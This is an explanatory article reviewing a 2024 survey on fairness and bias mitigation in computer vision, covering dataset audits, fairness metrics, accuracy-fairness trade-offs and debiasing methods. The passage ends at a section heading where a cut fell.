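# "Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision": the 2024 survey by Dehdashtian, Boddeti and colleagues

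## What the survey covers and where it says bias comes from

Computer vision is the part of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images and video, such as whose face is shown, whether a pedestrian is in the road, or what a person is doing. Most systems learn to do this from large collections of example images, and many work better for some groups of people than for others, or label those groups differently. Fairness researchers measure these differences, look for their causes and try to reduce them.

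In August 2024 seven researchers at Michigan State University, Rice University and the University of California, San Diego posted *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (Dehdashtian, He and colleagues, 2024), a survey with more than 280 references. They wrote it as a quick reference for newcomers and practitioners. Sepehr Dehdashtian and Ruozhen He share first authorship, and the last author, Vishnu Naresh Boddeti, co-wrote several of the studies the survey relies on. The US National Science Foundation and Amazon funded the work. It still appears to be a preprint. Dehdashtian's personal page lists it as one, and rankdblp's list of Dehdashtian's publications had no journal version in May 2026.

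Several earlier surveys cover fairness in machine learning, including one from 2023 by Parraga and colleagues that covers models combining vision and language. Dehdashtian and colleagues concentrate on older computer vision tasks, such as classifying images, detecting objects, recognising activities and analysing faces, and discuss newer models that handle images and text together more briefly. They leave out work whose main aim is privacy, transparency or accountability.

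### Why an image is harder than a table

The survey builds its terms on two attributes of the data. The target attribute, Y, is what the model has to predict. The sensitive attribute, S, should not affect the prediction. Examples are a person's gender, race or age, or sometimes the background of the picture.

In a model that sorts photographs into cooking and not cooking, Y is the activity and S is the gender of the person shown. Dehdashtian and colleagues expect that, without correction, the model will predict cooking at different rates for men and women. The difficulty is separating the person's appearance, which correlates with gender, from what the person is doing.

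Gaps between groups are easier to measure in tabular data than in images. COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants that fairness researchers often use, has a column for race, so anyone can compare outcomes by race. In a photograph, gender is spread over hair, clothes, face and build, and the same pixels may also show what the person is doing. Image datasets usually lack a separate label for the sensitive attribute, so someone has to add one before anyone can measure a gap between groups.

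### Where bias enters

The first source of bias is the world itself. Expensive cars are more common in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones, and a representative sample of street photographs will reflect that. The second is what people choose to publish. Owners and manufacturers of expensive cars like to photograph them in front of landmarks and beautiful scenery, so such cars and scenery are much more strongly correlated on the web than on the street. Since most large public datasets come from the web, they contain both patterns.

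Collection and annotation add more bias. A 2017 study by Shankar and colleagues, cited in the survey, found that the images in ImageNet and Open Images, two standard datasets, come disproportionately from America and Europe, and that models recognise things less reliably in pictures from other regions. Chen and Joo found that annotators of face datasets had introduced gender bias when they labelled facial expressions.

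The remaining source is the design of the model, meaning the loss (the quantity that training minimises), the way training samples the data, and the network's architecture. These count separately because two models trained on the same biased images can differ in how biased they are, so the data cannot be the whole explanation. For example, Iofinova and colleagues found that heavy pruning (shrinking a network by removing many of its connections) makes biases worse.

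Dehdashtian and colleagues nonetheless write that trained models "largely" inherit their biases from data, but they give no figure. A later study, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), labelled the perceived gender and race of people throughout LAION-400M, a web-scraped collection of some 400 million images with captions. It also examined two kinds of model trained on that collection: CLIP, which matches images to texts, and Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. A straight-line fit from how often a gender and a category occur together in the data predicted 60–70% of the models' gender bias, which fits "largely" quite well. This is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that removing an association from the data would remove a proportional amount of bias from the model. The unexplained 30–40% could be due to design choices, subtler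 patterns in the data or errors in the labels.

### Intrinsic dependence and spurious correlation

Dehdashtian and colleagues also describe bias more abstractly, with two small graphs. In both, the image X depends on the target attribute Y and the sensitive attribute S, and the aim is a prediction statistically independent of S. In one graph, Y and S are also related in the world, which the authors call intrinsic dependence. In the other, Y and S are unrelated in the world, and any link between them in the data is a spurious correlation.

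The survey has no worked examples for the graphs, but an earlier paper, *FairerCLIP*, by Dehdashtian, Lan Wang and Boddeti (2024), does. It uses high cheekbones and sex as an example of intrinsic dependence, on the grounds that men typically have higher cheekbones, and hair colour and sex as an example of spurious dependence. CelebA, a dataset of over 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each, includes labels for all of these attributes.

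Spurious correlation and intrinsic dependence are hard to tell apart, but the distinction matters because Dehdashtian and colleagues expect a model to become fair without losing accuracy only where the correlation is spurious. It also seems to matter in practice, since earlier correction methods for CLIP handled spurious correlations better than intrinsic dependence in the FairerCLIP experiments.

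Suppose a town has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 200 of each are blond, so hair colour (Y) and sex (S) are independent. If a web scraper collects every blond woman's photograph but only a quarter of everyone else's, the dataset will contain 200 blond women, 200 other women, 50 blond men and 200 other men. Half of its women are blond, but only a fifth of its men. A scraper that took faces at random would produce the same proportions in a second town where half of the women and a fifth of the men really are blond. The dataset gives P(Y, S | the image was collected), while the two graphs imply different P(Y, S). We can't infer the second quantity from the first without knowing how the images got into the dataset.

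The survey's examples are less clear-cut than they seem. Natural hair colour may well be independent of sex, but people dye their hair, and a photograph shows the dyed colour. If women in some population dye their hair blond more often than men do, the dependence exists in the world and the first graph applies. Cheekbone height depends on bone structure, but the CelebA label is a judgement about a photograph, and make-up, lighting or a smile could account for part of the correlation.

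"Intrinsic" is also a slightly unfortunate word. By the definition in the graphs, the link between expensive cars and rich neighbourhoods is intrinsic because it holds in the world and not just in the data, yet it is also the survey's opening example of social bias. Developers can therefore use the knowledge that a dependence is intrinsic to judge what to expect about accuracy, but not to decide whether a model should use the link.

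### Demographic and other biases

The survey also distinguishes demographic from non-demographic bias. Demographic bias is a difference in how a model behaves towards groups of people, as when face recognition is more accurate for lighter faces than for darker ones. Non-demographic bias involves things like clothing, texture or scenery. For example, a person re-identification system, which has to find the same person in footage from another camera, may score very well on a test set by matching clothes, but it will fail when the person comes back the next day in a different coat.

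Dehdashtian and colleagues draw this distinction but mostly ignore it, because both kinds of bias tend to have the same sources and the same algorithms reduce both. *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (2025) similarly groups work on spurious attributes and work on sensitive attributes under a single heading.

This is sensible for a catalogue of algorithms, but it blurs what would count as success. A re-identification system that stops relying on clothes is a better system, and testing it on footage from another day will confirm the improvement. That kind of test may not be enough for race or gender. A model can be accurate on new data and still treat groups differently, because the new data reflect the same social inequalities as the old.

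### Gender Shades and the LAION audits

*Gender Shades* (2018), the best-known measurement of demographic bias in the field, is now mostly of historical interest. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and broke the results down by gender and skin tone together. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and stayed under 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The study was influential because it combined the two categories. An average over all women, or over all darker-skinned people, would have understated the error rate for darker-skinned women. The survey at one point describes the programs as "many commercial face recognition systems", but there were only three, and they classified gender rather than identifying people.

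For web-scale data, the survey cites two audits that Boddeti co-authored. In the first, *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues compared captions in LAION-400M with those in the larger LAION-2B-en, which has about two billion images with English captions. They drew 3.2 million captions from the smaller set and 12.8 million from the larger, and ran them through pysentimiento, a program that estimates the probability that a text is hateful, targeted at someone, or aggressive. With a cut-off of 0.5, the program flagged 0.298% of captions in the smaller set and 0.344% in the larger.

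The survey reports this as a 12.26% increase in hate content. This is a relative increase, and a deliberately cautious one, because Birhane and colleagues compared the top of the 95% confidence interval for the smaller set (0.304%) with the bottom of the interval for the larger set (0.341%). The central estimates give a rise of about 15%. In absolute terms, the difference is roughly one extra flagged caption in every 2,000.

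The increase looks solid. The 160 separate files that make up the two datasets show the same pattern when compared one by one, and the larger set is worse at every cut-off Birhane and colleagues tried. The cause is less certain. LAION's makers had used CLIP to discard pairs whose caption did not match the image, and they loosened the matching threshold from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger set. Size and quality control therefore changed together, and Birhane and colleagues name the looser threshold as a possible explanation. They also relied on a single hate-speech classifier. One of their examples of a flagged caption is a political headline about immigrants and taxes, which some readers would consider partisan rather than hateful.

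The second audit, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* by Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, tested 14 publicly available CLIP models, some trained on LAION-400M and some on the two-billion set. Each model was shown 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, all with a neutral expression, the same lighting and the same grey T-shirt. For each portrait, the model chose the best of eight captions of the form "a photo of a ...", ending in human being, animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal or suspicious person. All except "human being" came from a test in OpenAI's original CLIP paper. The table gives the share of men whom the models labelled "criminal", with the LAION-400M figure first. ViT-L-14 is the largest of the three architectures, with 428 million parameters (adjustable numbers) compared with about 150 million for the others.

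| Men in the photographs | ViT-B-16 | ViT-B-32 | ViT-L-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 89.0% → 49.5% | 99.5% → 79.6% | 12.4% → 77.4% |
| Latino | 84.1% → 38.5% | 98.1% → 51.0% | 1.9% → 71.2% |
| White | 62.6% → 26.9% | 89.2% → 33.3% | 8.1% → 61.3% |
| Asian | 41.8% → 9.6% | 88.9% → 9.6% | 0.0% → 28.8% |

In the large model, more data made the "criminal" label far more common. The paper's abstract reports increases of 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men, but these are percentage points; the rate for Black men rose sixfold. In the two smaller models, more data made the label less common.

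The gap between groups is arguably more relevant to fairness than the overall rate, and it changed differently. In ViT-L-14, the difference between Black and White men grew from 4 points to 16. In ViT-B-32, the label became rarer for everyone, but much faster for White men, so the gap grew from 10 points to 46. The gap shrank only in ViT-B-16, from 26 points to 23. The smaller models are therefore a less reassuring counterexample than they seem.

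It is unclear how far these findings generalise. Only three of the architectures in the study came in versions trained on both datasets, and the result for large models comes from one model trained on the two-billion set. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that a different choice of labels, caption wording or architecture could reverse the result. They claim only that a standard method, followed exactly on very easy photographs, produced these outputs.

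The audit also could not trace the "criminal" label to particular training images. Girrbach and colleagues later found that men, and people their classifier labeled as Black or Middle Eastern, appear with crime-related content in LAION-400M more often than chance would predict. They also cite a 2025 study by Al Sahili and colleagues that found stronger gender and racial skew in CLIP models trained on the two-billion set.

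### What the datasets record

Dehdashtian and colleagues reviewed the datasets that fairness researchers use, task by task, and found that some attributes get far more attention than others. Gender is the most studied, across classification, face recognition, captioning, retrieval and several other tasks. Race and age follow, mainly in work on faces. Skin tone appears much less often. Illumination, which affects how well a camera captures any face, appears in only one dataset, Extended Yale B. Dehdashtian and colleagues call the concentration on gender a bias of the research community.

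A deeper problem is that in most of these datasets, annotators labeled people's gender and race by looking at the images, without asking the people in them. They usually chose between two genders and from a short list of races. The survey treats such labels as proxies, and cites Scheuerman and Brubaker's argument that technology workers have had a large part in deciding the categories.

Girrbach and colleagues produced the largest attempt so far to fill in missing labels for LAION-400M, and their checks illustrate how unreliable labels of perceived race can be. They had three multimodal models label a sample of the detected people, trained a classifier on the cases where the models agreed, and applied it to nearly 200 million detected people. Two human annotators then independently labelled 648 images. For race, the classifier had a Cohen's kappa of 0.638 against the humans, who had 0.654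 against each other (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The humans disagreed most over who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and over East Asian and Southeast Asian faces. For gender, the classifier and the humans never confused male with female, though they differed over when a picture was too unclear to label.

An audit that uses such labels measures how a model treats people whom someone perceived as belonging to a group. That may be appropriate if the concern is that the model reacts to appearance. If the audit is meant to compare self-identified groups, random labelling errors will mix the groups and make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

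The Chicago Face Database avoids much of this. Its 597 participants gave consent, received payment and chose their own race and gender, although from a fixed list of four races and two genders.

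## How fairness is measured and what it costs in accuracy

Once a dataset has labels for the sensitive attribute, researchers can compare how a model treats different groups. They can do this in several ways, and the results can conflict. Below are the main definitions of fairness that Dehdashtian and colleagues review. Ŷ is the model's prediction of the true label, Y. For yes-or-no labels, 1 means yes.

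### The definitions

Demographic parity requires the model to give each prediction at the same rate in every group:

P(Ŷ = y | S = s) = P(Ŷ = y | S = s′)

In the survey's example of university admissions, parity means that men and women have the same chance of admission. The formula omits the true label, so it does not account for who is eligible. Some researchers consider parity impractical for that reason.

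Equal opportunity looks only at people whose true label is positive, and requires the model to recognise them at the same rate in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = s) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = s′)

In admissions, this means that eligible men and eligible women have the same chance of getting in. Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people whose true label is negative, so mistaken positive predictions must also be equally common in every group:

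P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = s) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = s′), for y = 0 and y = 1

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined equalized odds and noted that a perfect predictor always satisfies it.

The survey's formula for equal opportunity is stricter than the one above because it requires P(Ŷ = y | Y = y) to match across groups for every label y, including the negative one. For a yes-or-no label, this makes it equivalent to equalized odds, since groups with equal rates of correct rejections also have equal rates of mistaken acceptances. The stricter formula is probably a slip, because the survey's admissions example mentions only eligible applicants.

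Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. People with similar representations must get similar predictions:

dist(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ≤ L · dist(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Here z is the representation, the list of numbers into which a model turns an image before making a prediction. L is a constant that limits how quickly predictions can change as representations change (a Lipschitz condition). Because the condition depends on how the model measures distance, a model whose representation places men and women far apart can treat otherwise similar men and women very differently and still satisfy it.

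Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have had the same chance of each prediction if their sensitive attribute had been different:

P(Ŷ(S←s) = y | X = x, S = s) = P(Ŷ(S←s′) = y | X = x, S = s)

The arrow means that we set the attribute to a value and let everything it influences change with it. Swapping the entry for gender on an application form is not enough, because gender may also have affected the applicant's school subjects or hobbies. This makes the definition hard to apply. Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) note in *Don't Throw It Away!*, a paper on automated decisions, that it requires exact knowledge of how the data were generated, and they compute it only for synthetic data. For a photograph, someone would have to decide which features of the face, clothes and setting depend on the person's gender.

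Finally, bias amplification compares a model with its training data:

amplification = bias in the model's predictions − bias in the training data

Suppose women appear in 65% of the training photographs labelled "cooking" and in 80% of the photographs the model labels "cooking". The model has amplified the imbalance by 15 percentage points. A model that reproduced the 65% would have no amplification, but it could still fail every group fairness definition above. Wang and Russakovsky later refined the measure to account for how common each group is in the data.

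Real models rarely satisfy a group fairness definition exactly, so researchers report the size of the gap. In *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024) measure the gap for demographic parity as the absolute difference between two groups in the rate of positive predictions. For equal opportunity, they compute this difference only among examples whose true label is positive. For equalized odds, they compute it separately for examples with positive and negative true labels, then average the two.

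### A worked example

If 60 of 100 people in group A and 30 of 100 in group B truly have the positive label, a perfect classifier selects exactly those people. Its equal opportunity and equalized odds gaps are zero, but its demographic parity gap is 30 percentage points.

To close the parity gap, the classifier must select the same share of both groups. If it selects 45%, it will miss at least 15 actual positives in group A and wrongly select at least 15 people in group B. Any common rate between 30% and 60% leads to at least 30 errors among the 200 people, so accuracy is at most 85%. Rates outside that range cause more errors. The table shows the best possible classifier in each case, with gaps in percentage points.

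| Share selected | Errors in A | Errors in B | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of A, 30% of B | 0 | 0 | 100% | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% of both | 30 | 0 | 85% | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| 45% of both | 15 | 15 | 85% | 0 | 25 | 23 |
| 60% of both | 0 | 30 | 85% | 0 | 0 | 21 |

Closing the parity gap therefore creates an equalized odds gap of more than 20 points in every case. The common rate also determines which group the errors affect. At 30%, the classifier rejects half of the actual positives in group A, while at 60% it wrongly selects 30 people in group B.

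The example illustrates a general result. According to *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019), demographic parity forces at least one group to have an error rate of at least half the difference between the groups' base rates (the share of each group whose true label is positive). In the example, this minimum is 15%, and both groups have that error rate when 45% of each group is classified as positive. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved a related lower bound on the two groups' combined errors in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*.

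Dehdashtian, Boddeti and colleagues claim that intrinsic dependence "necessarily" brings a trade-off between performance and fairness. This is correct for demographic parity, since different base rates are a form of dependence and parity then rules out perfect accuracy. It does not follow for equal opportunity or equalized odds, which a perfect classifier satisfies despite the dependence. Under these two definitions, a trade-off appears only when the model cannot predict the label perfectly, which is usually the case.

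### Two trade-offs and three regions

Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti separate the cost that comes from the labels from the cost that comes from the images. Their data-space trade-off is the best mix of utility (here, accuracy) and fairness that a model can attain from the given images. They define it as the encoder f, the part of the model that turns an image X into a representation, that minimises

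(1 − λ) · (loss in predicting Y from f(X)) + λ · Dep(f(X), S | Y = y)

Dep measures statistical dependence, and is zero when the representation contains no information about S among images with the same label Y. For demographic parity, Dep is measured across all images, regardless of label. When λ is 0, the objective counts only accuracy, and raising λ toward 1 shifts the weight to fairness. Solving the problem for many values of λ produces a curve showing the trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

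The label-space trade-off uses the same formula, but the representation can be anything computed from the true labels Y and S, instead of from the image. No method can achieve a better trade-off on the task.

The two curves divide a plot of accuracy against fairness into three regions. Points below the data-space curve are possible with the given data, and points beyond the label-space curve are impossible. The authors call the area between the curves "possible with extra data".

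They estimated both curves with U-FaTE, a neural network whose final encoding step has an exact solution. On CelebA and on a table of US census records, the label-space curve for equal opportunity and equalized odds was almost flat at 100% accuracy, as expected from the worked example. The data-space curve was lower by about 20 points when the fairness requirement was loose and about 40 when it was strict. The accuracy lost to these two kinds of fairness therefore came from what the model could not infer from the data.

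Outside computer vision, *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) describes a similar pattern for equalized odds. On a standard banking dataset, reducing a large violation lowered accuracy only a little, but the loss grew steeply as the violation approached zero. A developer who accepts a small remaining gap may avoid most of that loss.

### How close existing models come

Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti then compared their curves with more than 900 supervised image models and more than 100 CLIP models. They fitted a simple classifier to the supervised models' representations and used the CLIP models zero-shot, meaning without training examples for the task. On CelebA, the task was to predict high cheekbones, and the sensitive attribute combined sex and age. On FairFace, a collection of face photographs labelled with seven race groups, the task was to predict sex, and the sensitive attribute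 was race.

Most of the models were far from the estimated limits. The CLIP models did poorly on cheekbones, which the authors attribute to the label being uncommon even in very large training sets. The best supervised models reached the data-space curve on CelebA only at its unfair end, with equal opportunity and equalized odds gaps above 11 points and parity gaps above 20.

The survey also gives FairFace figures for three methods designed to produce fair representations. Each cell shows accuracy, then the gap in points for the fairness definition at the top of the column.

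| | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARL | 93.39%, 1.34 | 91.60%, 3.04 | 92.49%, 6.09 |
| FairHSIC | 91.02%, 1.33 | 93.43%, 2.13 | 91.41%, 5.91 |
| OptNet-ARL | 92.94%, 1.70 | 93.39%, 2.34 | 93.33%, 5.80 |
| Data-space estimate | 96.17%, 0.26 | 97.93%, 1.13 | 94.39%, 3.08 |
| Label-space estimate | 100%, 0 | 100%, 0 | 100%, 3.10 |

The data-space estimate is more accurate and fairer than all three methods in every column. The authors conclude that FairFace has no real trade-off, because a model can reduce unfairness there without losing accuracy. Even parity requires little loss of accuracy on this dataset, because perfect predictions leave a parity gap of only 3.10 points (last cell). The proportions of men and women must therefore be similar across the race groups. By the arithmetic of the worked example, closing a gap that size between two equal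 groups would lower accuracy by about 1.5 points.

Among the existing supervised models, the more accurate ones tended to be fairer by equal opportunity and equalized odds, but among the CLIP models on FairFace, the more accurate ones tended to be less fair. A model well inside the frontier can improve in both accuracy and fairness, so comparing existing models gives little evidence about whether a trade-off is unavoidable.

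### How reliable the estimated limits are

Some supervised models exceeded the data-space curve on FairFace. Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti think that extra training data, from collections such as LAION and ImageNet-22K, made this possible. Extra data plausibly explains why those models are good, but it can't explain how they exceeded a true data-space limit, which is defined as a property of the underlying distribution. A pre-trained model still predicts from the same photograph, and extra data can only help it find a function of the image closer to the best possible one. The estimated curve must therefore lie below the true limit for image models in general. One likely reason is that U-FaTE used a small feature extractor, made up of the first two blocks of a ResNet-18 network and one further layer.

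The U-FaTE paper acknowledges that the method is not guaranteed to find the optimum and that its curves are "likely to be suboptimal". The survey describes the same results less carefully, as "near-optimal" trade-offs and "the best achievable limits".

Another problem could push the estimates the other way. The authors write that they used all available samples, without separate training and test sets, to find the best attainable result. A model usually does better on images it has already seen, so this could make the limit look too high. However, the supplement lists 182,637 training samples for CelebA, fewer than the full dataset contains. Neither the paper nor the supplement states which images the authors used to score the competing models. If the models had not been trained on those images, part of their measured distance from the limit may be the ordinary difference between training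 and test performance.

The formulas for the gaps also compare two groups, but the experiments used four groups on CelebA and seven on FairFace. The paper does not explain how it combined the groups' results into one number. The finding that most models could be both fairer and more accurate seems fairly safe because the distances on CelebA were so large, but the exact distances are much less certain.

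In *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation*, Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor (2024) tried to find the limit without training a complicated representation. They point out that such training can settle on a poor solution, so it is hard to know whether a learned curve is close to the best one. They showed that, for computing the limit, inputs from the same group can be merged if they have the same probabilities for each label. With a yes-or-no label, a computer can then work with the numbers between 0 and 1, divided into small steps, instead of millions of possible images.

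Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, take a different route and provide the kind of guarantee that U-FaTE lacks. They start from each person's probability of having the positive label. Without a fairness requirement, the most accurate rule selects everyone whose probability is at least ½. Under demographic parity, the best rule moves the threshold in opposite directions for the two groups:

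½ + λ/(2π₁) for one group and ½ − λ/(2π₀) for the other

Here π₁ and π₀ are the groups' shares of the population, and λ sets how strongly the rule corrects for unfairness. If the groups are the same size and λ is 0.2, the thresholds are 0.7 and 0.3, so a person with a probability of 0.6 is selected in one group and rejected in the other. Sharma and colleagues proved that their estimates converge to the true values for any fixed λ, and calculated how many samples this takes.

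Sharma and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data, on CIFAR-10H (small images with labels from many annotators) and on Adult, a table of census data. At each level of fairness, it had a lower error than the competing algorithms, except for Kozdoba and colleagues' method under demographic parity. They argue that this is because Kozdoba's method optimises a substitute for the true trade-off, so it can make other algorithms look worse than they are. They did not test U-FaTE. Their rule also requires each person's group as an input when it makes a decision, and a vision model often lacks that information.

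### Whether the limits are the right ones

In a later talk, *Towards a Science of Trustworthy AI*, Boddeti proposes a research programme to find such limits. AI is becoming critical infrastructure, he argues, and "every other form of infrastructure has a science of its limits." He criticises the common practice of choosing one penalty for unfairness, training a model and reporting a single number. He says researchers should instead prove which trade-offs are inherent, measure how far current systems are from those limits, and build systems that come closer. He wants to extend this work to privacy and robustness, and to cases where a system must meet several requirements at once.

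Knowing the limit of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy helps developers decide what to change. They can look for a better training method if a model is far from the limit, but may need different data or a different goal if it is already close. The limit always depends on the set of labels, however, and several researchers think the labels themselves are the source of the problem.

In the earlier example of two groups of 100, the records themselves could be biased. If 45 people in each group are truly qualified, but biased assessors marked 15 unqualified people in group A as positive and overlooked 15 qualified people in group B, the records will still show 60 and 30 positives. A classifier that correctly selects the 45 qualified people in each group will be only 85% accurate against these records. A classifier that matches the records perfectly will have no recorded equal opportunity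 gap, yet it will select all the qualified people in group A and only two thirds of those in group B. The apparent loss of accuracy from parity is entirely due to the assessors' mistakes, and fairness measures that use the true label do not reveal this.

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this point in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* They show that for a biased dataset, there are always ideal distributions on which the same classifier is both optimally fair and optimally accurate, and conclude that researchers should measure accuracy against unbiased data. *How to be fair?* (2024) goes further and calls the trade-off false, because both accuracy and fairness are measured on data that researchers already assume to be biased. In *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, Cooper and Abrams (2021) complain that work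 on the trade-off has examined fairness closely but paid little attention to what accuracy means.

Some experiments support this. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) used a dataset of 856 school students with two sets of labels: people's guesses about how the students would do, and their actual results. Models were trained on the guesses. Fairer models were less accurate when judged against the guesses, but fairness and accuracy improved together when judged against the actual results. The dataset is small and tabular, and the authors accept that the actual results are probably still somewhat biased. Rateike and colleagues likewise found in one comparison that a fairer policy did worse against a biased substitute for the truth but about equally well against the truth, though they had assumed that ability was equally distributed across groups.

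Dutta and colleagues' theorem shows that an ideal distribution exists, but not that it describes the real world. In the example, the records look the same whether the base rates are 60% and 30% or the assessors were biased, so only outside evidence can distinguish the two cases. The objection also matters more for some labels than for others, since annotators' judgements about high cheekbones are much easier to doubt than a label for whether a photograph contains a bicycle.

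Even with good labels, a trade-off on one dataset may not be permanent. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, cites work in which researchers improved both fairness and accuracy by collecting more data or correcting for bias in their existing data. This is consistent with Boddeti's view, because new information can move the data-space limit. Developers should therefore be wary of treating an estimated curve as a reason to accept less fairness.

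Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023) raise a different objection in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*. They argue that choosing which measures of utility and fairness to put on the axes is a decision about values, which cannot be made mathematically. Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, show how much this choice can matter. In an example with German credit data, they replaced accuracy with the lender's expected profit and measured fairness by the applicants' welfare. When fairness meant maximizing the welfare of the worst-off group, the lender could keep about 98% of its maximum profit. When it meant equal welfare for all groups, removing the inequality left the lender with less than 75%. Lending rules that had offered the best mix of accuracy and equal opportunity were often poor choices under either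 definition of fairness.

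## Methods for reducing bias in vision models

If most existing models are far from the estimated limits, better methods should bring them closer. Dehdashtian and colleagues describe four families of methods, which hide the sensitive attribute from the model, remove it from the representation, rebalance the training data, or adjust the model's scores and loss.

### Hiding the sensitive attribute

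The simplest approach changes only the input. For tabular data, a developer deletes the column for race or gender. For photographs, they blur faces or remove people from the image, then train the model as usual.

Removing a sensitive attribute from the input usually fails because the rest of the input still reveals it. A postcode can indicate race in a credit application, and a tie or a dress can indicate gender when the face is blurred. Blurring can also remove information needed for the task, since it is hard to recognise an activity without seeing the person doing it.

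Removing a sensitive attribute from a model's input may do little to reduce bias. In *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2021) used census records to predict whether people in Washington state had a job, with age as the sensitive attribute. Deleting age from the input barely changed the trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity for any method they tested. It made their own method slightly worse because the records then contained less information.

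### Removing it from the representation

Fair representation learning changes the encoder, not the images. Developers use images labelled with a target attribute, Y, and a demographic attribute, S, to train the encoder to produce a representation, Z, that is informative about Y but not about S. If Z is independent of S, any later prediction made from Z alone is also independent of S, which gives demographic parity.

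Most debiasing methods in computer vision do this with an adversary, a second network that tries to predict S from Z. The encoder minimises

(1 − λ) · (error in predicting Y) − λ · (adversary's error in predicting S)

so it does best when the classifier succeeds and the adversary fails. Training alternates between the encoder and the adversary, and every update to one changes the problem for the other. The process can oscillate or settle on a poor solution. In the census experiments, the results of adversarial training varied a lot from run to run.

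Training the encoder to make the adversary as wrong as possible can still leave S recoverable. If S is a yes-or-no attribute and the adversary is wrong every time, reversing its guesses recovers S perfectly. Roy and Boddeti therefore trained the encoder to make the adversary as uncertain as possible instead.

The survey also argues that adversaries detect only "mean dependence", or differences in averages, so they would miss a difference between groups whose representations have the same average but a different spread. This claim seems too strong for most attributes that vision researchers study. Suppose the representation Z is a single number that is 0 for every man and either −1 or 1, equally often, for women. The averages are equal, but a flexible adversary can learn that 0 means "man" and guess gender correctly every time.

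Sadeghi and colleagues prove a narrower result about adversaries trained with squared error. An encoder defeats the best possible adversary of this kind when the average of the sensitive attribute S is the same at every value of the representation Z. If S is age, its spread could still depend on Z, so Z could still contain information about age. But if S is coded as 0 or 1, its average is the probability of a 1, so a constant average means Z contains no information about S. The weakness therefore matters for continuous attributes, and much less for categories like those in CelebA.

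### Kernel measures and the closed-form solution

The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) replaces the adversary with a formula:

HSIC(Z, S) = sum of Cov²(α(Z), β(S)) over many functions α and β

Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The functions come from a kernel, a formula for how similar two data points are. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only if Z and S are independent. If the example above has equal numbers of men and women, with women coded as 1, the covariance of Z and S is zero, but the covariance of Z² and S is 0.25, which HSIC detects.

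In practice, researchers avoid listing the functions by making one table of how similar each pair of images is in the representation Z and another of how similar each pair is in the sensitive attribute S. They centre both tables, multiply the matching entries and add up the results. A large total means that images with similar representations tend to share the sensitive attribute.

HSIC does not solve the training problem by itself. Quadrianto and colleagues minimised it by gradient descent, which may never reach the best solution, and their method gave a worse trade-off than the one Sadeghi and colleagues propose. Sadeghi and colleagues made the problem exactly solvable by applying functions to S but not to Z:

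Dep(Z, S) = sum of Cov²(Zⱼ, β(S)) over the coordinates of Z and many functions β

Their method then works as follows:

1. A pre-trained network turns each image into features. For CelebA, this was a ResNet-18 that produced 256 numbers per face.
2. A kernel expands the features into a longer list of non-linear functions of them (1,000 for CelebA). Each coordinate of Z will be a weighted sum of these functions, so only the weights are unknown.
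3. One matrix records how strongly any choice of weights depends on Y, and another records how strongly it depends on S. The method multiplies the first by 1 − λ and the second by λ, then subtracts.
4. It looks for the weights with the largest difference, relative to the variance of the resulting coordinate. Then it looks for the next best weights that give an uncorrelated coordinate, and so on. This is a generalised eigenvalue problem, which standard software can solve directly. The weights are the eigenvectors, and the eigenvalues are their scores.
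5. It discards coordinates with negative eigenvalues, because at the chosen λ they reveal too much about S for what they contribute about Y.
6. An ordinary classifier learns to predict Y from the coordinates that remain.

The result is the global optimum of the problem in step 4. U-FaTE uses the same kind of solver for its final encoding step.

Because the simplified measure never transforms Z, it is zero in the example with −1, 0 and 1, even though Z reveals everyone's gender. Sadeghi and colleagues argue that this rarely matters, since Z is a low-dimensional projection of high-dimensional data and such projections tend to be roughly normally distributed. They acknowledge that the measure detects only differences in means if this assumption fails. In their experiments, it rose and fell along with other measures of dependence and unfairness, which is reassuring. But the survey says the method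 captures "all non-linear statistical dependencies" without mentioning the assumption. The survey's criticism of adversaries arguably applies better to its authors' own solver.

It is also unclear how much the kernel helps with typical vision data. On CelebA, an older method from the same group did just as well, even though it measures only linear dependence. Sadeghi and colleagues say this is because both attributes are categorical.

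### What it costs to erase an attribute

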